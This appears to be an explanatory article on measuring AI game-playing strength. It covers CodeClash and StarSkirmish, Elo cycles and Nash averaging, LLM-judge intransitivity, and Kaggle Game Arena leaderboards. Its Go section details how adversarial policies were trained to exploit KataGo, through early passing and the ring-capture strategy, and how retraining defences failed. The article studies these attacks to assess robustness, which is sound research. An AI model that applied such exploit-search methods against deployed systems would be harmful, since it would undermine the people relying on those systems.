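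Claude's Core War rating depends on both its opponents and the task. Claude earned it against seven other models, whose programs may share weaknesses that human programs lack. Several tactics can also succeed in Core War. Some programs copy themselves, some scan the memory for an enemy and others scatter destructive instructions, so a program that is good against one tactic may be poor against another. Claude also came first in a separate Core War test in which six models competed at the same time, but its opponents were again all models, and GPT-5 mini didn't take part.

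The ladder also tests a different skill, because each opponent's program stays the same and a model may have to maintain its own code for hundreds of rounds. A tournament lasts 15 rounds, and the opponent revises its program before each one. Claude created more than 30 files in an average tournament and never used most of them again, which could do more harm over hundreds of rounds.

The researchers could separate these explanations by running both models' finished tournament programs against all 264 human programs, with no further editing, last-round rule or selection of the best run. If GPT-5 mini's programs still won more often, the difference would have to come from the opponents.

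### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025. In March 2026, CodeClash's leaderboard still listed only those eight. By July, the project's public code included three new arenas, for a Bomberman-style game, supply-chain negotiation and cyber defence, but the project's overview gave no results for newer models.

A later CodeClash experiment compared models only with each other. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) describes training a small open-weight model on records of earlier tournaments and testing it against the original in BattleSnake. A version trained on self-play won eight rounds and lost two. One trained on records from Gemini 2.5 Pro won two and lost one, and one trained on records from another Qwen model won one and lost four. These counts exclude rounds in which one side won every simulation or every simulation was a tie. The results suggest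 that the self-play version improved on the original, but they don't show how either would do against a human program.

The closest recent evidence comes from StarSkirmish, a separate benchmark in which models write programs that play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has an hour to write a program and test it in practice games. For the September version, McPheeters (2026, *StarSkirmish Bench*) pooled 50 model-written programs with nine human-written ones and three demonstration programs, and fitted Elo ratings to all the games. Every program played every other equally often, so about 80% of a model's games were against other models' programs or its own other attempts. A model's rating could rise because it was good at beating those programs, even if it did no better against the human-written ones.

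The October version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), dropped the games between models and replaced Elo ratings with win rates against 10 human-written programs and the three demonstration programs. A new model's score no longer depends on which other models take part, so later generations can be tested against the same programs.

GPT-6 Astra came first in October. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 won between 37% and 39% of their games. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs (Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain), which corresponds to a rating about 450 points below theirs.

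In October 2026, models given an hour to work still trailed the best human-written StarCraft programs. McPheeters acknowledges that the time limit holds the models back, but notes that human tournaments are harder than this test, which uses only three two-player maps. Whether newer models could beat gigachad or finish the CodeClash ladders is unknown.

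## Go programs: superhuman ratings and losses to weak opponents

In CodeClash, the model with the highest RobotRumble rating lost every round to a human program from outside its pool. In Go, KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, had an estimated rating hundreds of points above the best human's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to a novice.

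In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo got a superhuman rating

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search ranked highest and to predict the games' results. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

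Programs far beyond human level can only really be evaluated against each other, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out. Wang and colleagues therefore had to estimate KataGo's rating in steps, using the scale of a website that rates professional players:

1. ELF OpenGo, an older program, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, a lead of roughly 400 points. The best human's rating was 3845, so ELF OpenGo's was at least 4245.
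2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was at least as good, which made its rating about 4395.
3. A newer KataGo network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early one. After allowing for differences in search, the researchers put it about 1,660 points lower, at 2740, the level of a weak professional.
4. In games among KataGo's own networks, 512 visits of search were worth about 1,760 points. That brought the newer network to 4500.

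A rating of 4500 implies that KataGo would beat the best human about 98% of the time, but only the first step in estimating that rating used games against people. A program that wins 20 games out of 20 could have a true win rate as low as 83%, which would lower every later rating in the chain by about 120 points. The chain also assumes that rating differences can be added together. When Wang and colleagues estimated the rating of another program, AlphaZero, from its results against weaker programs, they got 3813, 3419 or 3174, depending on which program and search setting they used as the anchor. These ratings correspond to ranks from almost the best in the world to about 300th.

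KataGo's lead over people is wide enough to survive errors of this size, and even top professionals normally can't beat it.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies, programs that learn to beat one particular opponent. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they switched it to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

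Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead on points, and the adversary then passed to end the game. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

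Games between the two versions of KataGo did not reveal this difference. Only the unpatched version had the weakness, yet the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against it, which would put the patched version's rating about 31 points lower.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the ordinary version, and more search didn't prevent this:

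| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo could still have won and let it search each for a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

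A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so those games alone would give the adversary a rating above 5100. But it also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level on a scale that runs from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary was somewhat disadvantaged in these games because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

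Another member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo run by other people, which was the strongest bot on KGS at the time. The strategy worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. The same strategy also beat Leela Zero, a separate program, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

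### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The adversary's results got steadily worse, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

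Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence, which the developers had since extended, and tested two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual design was causing the weakness. They trained new adversaries against all three.

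| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
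| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that the defender had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But training the adversary that won 81% of games against this version of KataGo took less than 5% of the compute used to train that version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues report that a person can defend against all of them about equally easily. What KataGo learned from one variation did not carry over to the next.

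The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that don't rely on a program playing only against itself, might eventually make a Go program secure.

### Why ratings can't describe a cycle

KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single rating for each player can't represent this cycle, because KataGo would have to be rated both above and below the adversary.

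Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. Each competitor wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one side actually wins 70% of the games.

If an exact copy of A joins the pool, C has two opponents it usually beats and B has two it usually loses to. The joint fit then puts C 35 points above A and B 35 points below A.

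| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted, three competitors | Predicted, with a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| B against C | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| C against A | 70% | 50% | 55% |

C now has the highest rating, although no player's strength has changed. The fitted ratings even predict that C will usually beat B. With ten copies of A in the pool instead of two, C's lead over B grows from 70 points to about 218.

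Adding copies of a program can distort the ratings when the results contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This could affect any leaderboard that lists many versions of the same model. If the ratings already fit every result, copies cause no distortion because they add no new information.

### Separating strength from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split any set of results into a part that ratings can describe and a part that they can't. First convert each win rate into the rating lead it implies. Then

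lead of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

where r(i) is i's average lead over everyone in the pool, counting zero against itself, and c(i, j) is whatever remains. The difference between the two averages is the transitive part of the result, and c is the cyclic part. Elo ratings can fit every result exactly only if c is zero for every pair. This is the same as requiring A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A to add up to zero. In the 70% cycle they add up to about 440 points.

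Most cases are mixed. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C 64% of the time, but A and C are even. A is rated 67 points above C. The cyclic part is also 67 points in every pair, and between A and C it favours C, so it cancels A's rating advantage.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among real Go programs in published results for Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. The value version of AlphaGo used a network that judges positions, and the policy version used a network that suggests moves.

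| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. The extended rating gives each program two more numbers, x and y, and predicts

probability that i beats j = σ(r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j))

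where σ turns a rating gap into a probability, as in style control. The extra term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. A closer fit was likely in any case, since the extended ratings used 24 numbers to describe only 28 pairs.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to address the problem of copies. The method finds a mixture of competitors that no other mixture can beat on average, and rates everyone by their results against it. In the 70% cycle, the mixture is one third each of A, B and C. If a copy of A is added, it takes half of A's third, and no competitor's rating changes.

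A drawback of this method is that if one competitor beats all the others, the mixture contains only that competitor, and results against anyone else stop counting. A small change in the results can also change the mixture abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call the method "a harsh master". When they applied it to 20 players' scores on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs. This suggests that the programs had led on plain averages because so many of the games suited them.

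More recent work applies the same idea to language models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues found in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that redundant data can bias Elo-based ratings on leaderboards where users submit the prompts. In *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Marris, Liu and colleagues developed ratings that don't change when copies are added, even in contests with more than two sides.

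### Errors without a cycle

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can also put competitors in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best, since it has the advantage against both opponents. But player 2 wins more games in total, and fitting Elo ratings to all the results together puts it 77 points ahead of player 1.

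Bertrand and colleagues add a second number to each player's rating to measure consistency. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Their example includes a player who is strong but inconsistent. They hid a fifth of the results in a range of games and predicted them from the rest, and their method did better than Elo on average.

They also analyzed games between human players, 4.7 million of online chess and 1.7 million of StarCraft II. The chess results were fully transitive when limited to pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. The StarCraft results were less transitive, even among pairs with at least 200 games. However, adding more numbers does not guarantee a correct order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example without cycles in which the transitive part of such a split still ranks the players wrongly.

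### Where cycles occur

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common at middling levels of skill. They compare the structure of a game to a spinning top, with skill as its height and the number of cycles as its width. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles that can form cycles.

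"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses strategies that nobody would play in a serious game. Each one first places stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that identifies it. Both players then check a list of which strategy is supposed to beat which, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The list can be written to arrange the strategies in any cycle.

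Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape by running tournaments of about 1,000 programs of varying strength in several small games. They found the widest cycles among programs of middling strength, but their version of Go used a 3-by-3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

If cycles become rare as skill rises, a program as strong as KataGo should be part of very few. Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against that expectation. The two results are compatible if KataGo is still far from perfect play. No opponent can beat a perfect player on average, so a perfect player can't be part of a cycle. KataGo's losses to the adversary therefore suggest that a rating 600 points above the best human is still some way from perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that training algorithms can find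 weak strategies that happen to beat a strong opponent, and the adversary fits that description.

### Cycles among language models and their judges

Small samples make cycles look more common than they are. If three models are equally strong, chance decides which model wins each pair's series of games. Two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle, so the models will appear to form one a quarter of the time.

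*Game Arena* (2026) shows that small samples can produce cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles. The complete results contained no cycles, but samples of 1,000 games contained two on average. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reported many cycles among language models in every board game it tested except chess, and attributed them to strengths that matter only against certain opponents. But it ran only three rounds of games between all the pairs, so many of those cycles could be due to chance.

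AI judges can also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the chatbots differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, nearly as often as random choices would.

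These cycles mostly disappeared when results were averaged across all instructions. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 chatbots when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. But the leads were still inconsistent in size, so ranking the chatbots by win rate against one fixed opponent gave an order that depended on the opponent. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking closer to Arena's, raising the correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%.

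A careful judge can still produce a cycle. Suppose it ranks three answers in the order A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and in each pair prefers the answer that ranks higher on two of the three criteria. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices in this way, as a mixture of several consistent rankings. The same could happen on Arena if some users care most about accuracy and others about style.

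Human votes on Arena also depart from the Bradley-Terry model in a way that doesn't involve cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that those between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict, and those between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. Similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters may agree more easily on which is better. The ratings therefore tend to understate how often users prefer the better of two versions, which is often what a company testing an update most wants to know.

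### Typical opponents and the worst one

These losses arguably don't make KataGo's rating wrong, because a rating summarises results against the opponents in the pool and doesn't guarantee a win against every possible opponent. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. If KataGo wins 99.9% of its ordinary games, and one opponent in 1,000 uses the ring strategy and always wins, its overall win rate falls only to 99.8%.

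This is a good defence of the rating as an average, but only if the opponents stay the same. After the research came out, other people used the ring strategy to beat several top programs. KataGo's networks don't learn during play, so anyone who finds a winning strategy against one of them can use it repeatedly.

Average strength is the right measure for someone who wants a practice partner, an analysis of a finished game or a forecast for an ordinary tournament. Worst-case strength matters when opponents can study a system and exploit its mistakes, as they could with the automated trading systems that Wang and colleagues mention. A high rating gives little assurance in those cases, because an attacker won't behave like a typical opponent.

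Measuring worst-case strength requires searching for attacks and reporting both how often they succeed and how much compute it took to find them. In 2022, an attack found using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training succeeded 97.3% of the time against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Such a figure is only a lower bound on a system's vulnerability. For example, KataGo's later networks looked safe against the original adversary until researchers trained a new one.

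## Kaggle Game Arena: one rating from many games and a changing pool

KataGo only plays Go, but the general-purpose language models on Kaggle Game Arena play each other at chess, poker and other games. Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, has run this public platform with Google DeepMind since August 2025. Each game has its own ratings or scores, and since 2026 the platform has also combined ten games into a single rating. New models keep joining the pool, so an unchanged model's rating can go up or down.

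### The designers' case for contests

Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, begins with the weaknesses of other tests. A fixed set of questions stops separating models once they all score near 100%, and the answers may have been in a model's training data. Human votes avoid these problems but depend on taste. In a game, the rules determine the winner, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Chess.com's report on the launch, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calling the platform an "objective & evergreen benchmark".

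The word "objective" is fair, since nobody has to judge whether a position is checkmate. Hassabis also wrote that the models didn't yet play very well. Google acknowledged that Stockfish, a specialised chess program, would beat every leading language model. The best model on the chess leaderboard could still be a weak chess player.

### Chess with the weakest model at zero

The September 2026 report *Game Arena* describes the chess benchmark. It gives the number of models as ten, but the chess ratings cover 11. Each pair played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. Before every move, the model received the current position and all earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it had three more tries and lost the game if they all failed.

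The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and set the rating of the lowest-rated AI, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1297. If DeepSeek left the pool, Claude Haiku 4.5 would be rated 0, and every remaining rating would drop by about 122 points.

A lead of 1325 points implies odds of about 2,000 to 1, which 40 games between two models can't measure. The lead comes from adding up smaller leads over the models in between. Part of it reflects the ability to keep track of the board. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while the weakest models consistently needed more than five.

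All the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second version that began from 20 popular openings. Only the top two models changed places in the ranking.

### An outside scale from chess engines

To connect these ratings to something outside the pool, the researchers also had the models play Stockfish at several reduced strengths. The reference ratings for those strengths came from CCRL, a project that rates chess programs. For example, if a model scores 64% against a version of Stockfish rated 1500 and 36% against one rated 1700, both results put the model at 1600.

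*Game Arena* warns that this is less reliable outside the range of the engine's levels. If the weakest version is rated 1300 and a model loses all 40 games against it, the model's rating is probably below about 860. But it could be 300 or 100, because a model at either level would usually lose all 40 games. The same problem arises above the strongest level used. A weakened engine may also make different mistakes from a person with the same rating, so even a good fit doesn't guarantee the same results against people.

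Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, cites Gemini 3's chess rating, which is higher than the Gemini 2.5 generation's, as evidence of rapid progress. The higher rating suggests that the newer models play better than the older ones, but showing that they play well would require an outside scale.

Estimates of a model's rating on human scales can also disagree. After the first tournament in August 2025, Kaggle estimated OpenAI's o3 at 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395 on a human scale, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). In December, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) put o3 at 758, above the average Chess.com player's 611. On a single Elo scale, a player rated 1686 would be expected to score about 99.5% against one rated 758.

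Kaggle's models played each other using only text, with no tools, while Kolasani and colleagues ran o3 at its low reasoning setting against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The engine's lowest level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each level above that adds 125 points. o3 always played Black, so the researchers added 35 points to its rating. It could ask for the board and a list of legal moves but didn't see the earlier moves. It lost the game if it took too long to respond.

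A rating of 758 doesn't fit o3's own results well either. o3 scored 71.9% against level 5, which corresponds to 750, and that result alone would put it at about 950. Its score of 3.0% against level 10, which corresponds to 1375, would put it at about 805. Both estimates are above 758, so o3 must have done worse than its rating predicts against some of the easier levels. Timeouts or invalid responses could explain this, because they can lose games against any opponent.

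The harness, meaning the software and prompts through which a model plays, also has a large effect. Kolasani and colleagues tested o4-mini at its low setting against an opponent that moved at random. The model scored 73.3% when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 96.7% when the prompt already contained them. The difference is about 410 rating points, though each score comes from only 30 games. The ratings of 1686 and 758 therefore each describe o3 with a particular harness and reasoning setting, and we can't tell from them whether its chess got better or worse between August and December.

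### Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and lost money at poker

*Game Arena* tested mostly the same models at poker and at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. It scored poker by the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
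| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | Not tested | Not tested |
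| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | Not tested |

Gemini 3 Pro probably lost money at poker because it played too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, more than any other model. Across the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between chess and Werewolf it is 0.62. A chess rating from this pool would have been a poor guide to poker, although Google described games in its announcement as a "robust signal" of general problem-solving intelligence.

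Luck is unlikely to explain such large differences, because each pair played 20,000 hands and played every deal twice, swapping cards and seats the second time.

The poker figures depend on the opponents too. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and large margins against weak opponents raised its average. A model that broke even against eight opponents and won 244 big blinds per 100 hands from the ninth would also average 27.1. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the four losing models' net losses, so removing it from the pool could lower the winners' figures considerably.

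A Bradley-Terry rating would have ignored the size of these wins. Ignoring it is better for predicting who will win the next match, but worse for predicting how much money the winner will make.

### Why Werewolf uses a game-theoretic rating

Each game of Werewolf has eight players. Two are Werewolves, who know each other and each night choose someone to eliminate. The others are four Villagers, a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. Every day, all the surviving players talk and then vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both Werewolves.

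A plain win rate would be misleading because players win as teams and some roles win more often than others. In 500 games with Gemini 3 Pro as all eight players, the village won 73.4% of the time under the standard rules. The researchers changed the rules until this fell to 56.7%, which still favors any model that draws a village role.

*Game Arena* therefore uses an equilibrium rating, which comes from an imaginary game between three players. One player chooses a role r, and the other two choose models a and b. If v(a, r) is the share of its games that model a wins in role r, the payoffs are:

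player who chose a: v(a, r) − v(b, r)

player who chose b: v(b, r) − v(a, r)

player who chose r: |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|

Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as the Seer and 41% as a Werewolf, while model B wins 50% and 40%. The third player earns 10 percentage points for choosing the Seer and only 1 for choosing the Werewolf, so the calculation gives more weight to roles in which the models' win rates differ more.

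The solution is a correlated equilibrium, which assigns a probability to every combination of a role and two models. It works as if a referee drew a combination at random and privately told each player what to choose, with the probabilities set so that no player expects to gain by disobeying. Many solutions can exist, and the researchers use the one that spreads the probabilities most widely, since otherwise a single role could decide the whole rating. They also adjust the win rates for uncertainty, so that roles with noisy results count for less.

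A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles drawn from this equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro's +0.10% therefore means only that it was about level with the strong opponents the equilibrium weights most heavily. The rating doesn't show whether the model plays Werewolf well by any outside standard, and it could fall below zero if a better model joined the pool.

Elo ratings for the same 31,472 games ranked the eight models in the same order as the more elaborate equilibrium ratings. But the Elo ratings put Gemini 3 Flash only 2 points above GPT-5.2, while the equilibrium ratings separated the two more clearly. Breaking the results down by role was more informative. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the Seer, who has to pass on secret information without arousing suspicion.

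### One rating from ten games

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combined the results of ten games into one leaderboard. Their November release covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and 147,015 episodes. An episode is a single game or, in poker, 100 hands. The ten games are:

- the board games chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action
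- poker, Bargaining, and Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones
- Word Association and Coin Game, which each pit two teams of two against each other

The platform stops scheduling matches between two models once it is clear which one ranks higher in a game. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 95.6% of the maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. Stopping early cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

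Poker still produced 29,932 episodes and chess only 8,838, so an ordinary fit would give poker more than three times as much weight. Plomecka and colleagues instead divide the weight of each result by N(g), the number of results from its game g, and maximise

sum over games g of [1 / N(g)] × sum over results in g of log(probability of that result)

Each game then has the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with 424.1, but the leading models' rankings vary widely from game to game.

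| Model | Unified rating | Chess | Four in a Row | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 1st | 1st | 39th | 1st | 2nd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 5th | 2nd | 5th | 5th | 6th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 8th | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 15th |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 4th | 9th |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 9th | 16th | 12th | 2nd | 1st |

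Carbon, the best model overall, is the worst of all 39 at Dots and Boxes, a children's game in which players draw lines to complete squares. Its predicted score against Claude Fable 5.2 is 60% based on the unified ratings, but less than 1% based on the ratings for Dots and Boxes alone. The study also gives each model a profile of six skills, and Carbon is at the upper end on all six, including planning and spatial reasoning. The profile also averages over games, so it doesn't show Carbon's weakness at Dots and Boxes.

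Two models can also have nearly equal overall ratings but very different strengths. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. When they played each other at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus won 54 games, drew one and lost 13. Sol won all eight chess games and 118 of the 200 poker games.

Reducing every result to a win, draw or loss discards more information in Bargaining than in chess. The two players divide a pool of items, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. A failed negotiation therefore counts as a draw, the same as a deal that gives both players an equally large payoff. Arena's ratings similarly treat two useless answers like two excellent ones. Publishing the average payoff or the share of successful negotiations would show the difference.

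Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard assumes a single, transitive strength across all games, and that it weights games equally even if several test much the same thing. Half of the games are board games in which both players see everything, so skills useful in those games may count more than the designers intended. The ranking is still fairly robust. When the researchers tried six other ways of combining the games, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. Dropping any one game left the top four in place.

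Of the 39 models, 13 haven't played all ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon has no poker results, so its rating comes from the other nine games. A missing game could matter a lot, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is tenth overall but 27th of the 28 models ranked at poker.

### Why GPT-5.5's rating fell

The first release of the unified leaderboard covered 23 models and set the rating of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 0. GPT-5.5 led with 310.6. By the November release, 16 models had been added, and GPT-5.5 had dropped to fifth place with 283.6, although its entry had not changed.

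To keep the two releases comparable, Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models at 165.49. If they had set the weakest model to 0 again, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to lose 105 points instead of 27, because a different model is now the weakest.

The anchor affects the size of the drop in GPT-5.5's rating but can't affect the gap between two models. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, another unchanged model, is rated 106.4 in both releases, so GPT-5.5's lead over it shrank by 27 points. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank by only 5.5 points, and its lead over GPT-5.4 mini by 46. Random error is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the two ratings have standard errors of about 4 points each.

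Between the releases, Kaggle also reran eight other models with an updated harness. Their ratings rose by an average of 66 points, with gains ranging from 20.6 to 101.3. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 45.6 to 146.9. A reader who saw only those two ratings could mistake the gain for an improvement in the model.

GPT-5.5 thus faced 16 new opponents and eight that now played better. When a rating combines several games, adding a new model can change the rating gap between two old models even if both play as they did before. If one number described each model's strength, neither new opponents nor improved ones would systematically change GPT-5.5's lead over other unchanged models.

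Suppose A leads B by 400 points in one game and they are equal in another. A's average score against B is 70%, so the joint fit puts A 151 points ahead. Then C joins, leading A by 400 points in the first game and equal to both in the second. If every pair plays equally often, A's fitted lead over B falls to 115 points, even though their results against each other haven't changed.

The choice of matches can have a similar effect. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under the scheduling rule. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, and replacing the random outcomes with their expected scores hardly changed the gap. The simulated schedule gave these models fewer games against much weaker opponents, which pulled their ratings toward the middle of the pool.

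The ratings of unchanged models also moved. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 21.5 points and GPT-5.4 lost 11.4, while GPT-5.4 mini gained 19.2. The changed pool and schedule therefore probably caused much of GPT-5.5's 27-point drop, which isn't evidence that the model got worse. The study doesn't separate the effects of new opponents, rerun opponents and scheduling. Refitting the ratings without the new models, and then without the rerun ones, would give a better idea of each effect.

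The researchers caution that all their ratings depend on the models, games, filters and episodes included. They describe the scheduler's settings as rules of thumb, and they checked them against a complete set of real games only for chess. There, the scheduler found the same top five in all 200 trials while using 24% of the games, but its ratings typically differed from the full tournament's by 36 points. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact gaps between their ratings.

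### Solved games as an absolute standard

The result of perfect play is known for two of the ten games. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win on the standard board. In checkers, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Plomecka and colleagues list these results when describing the games, but they don't use them to grade the models.

Evaluators could have each model move first at Four in a Row against a program that plays perfectly, and report how often the model wins. A model that wins 80% of the time would keep that score when better models came out. Games where the model moves second would add no information, because it would lose however well it played. In checkers, the equivalent score is the share of games that the model draws. A program could also check each move and count how often the model throws away a won or drawn position.

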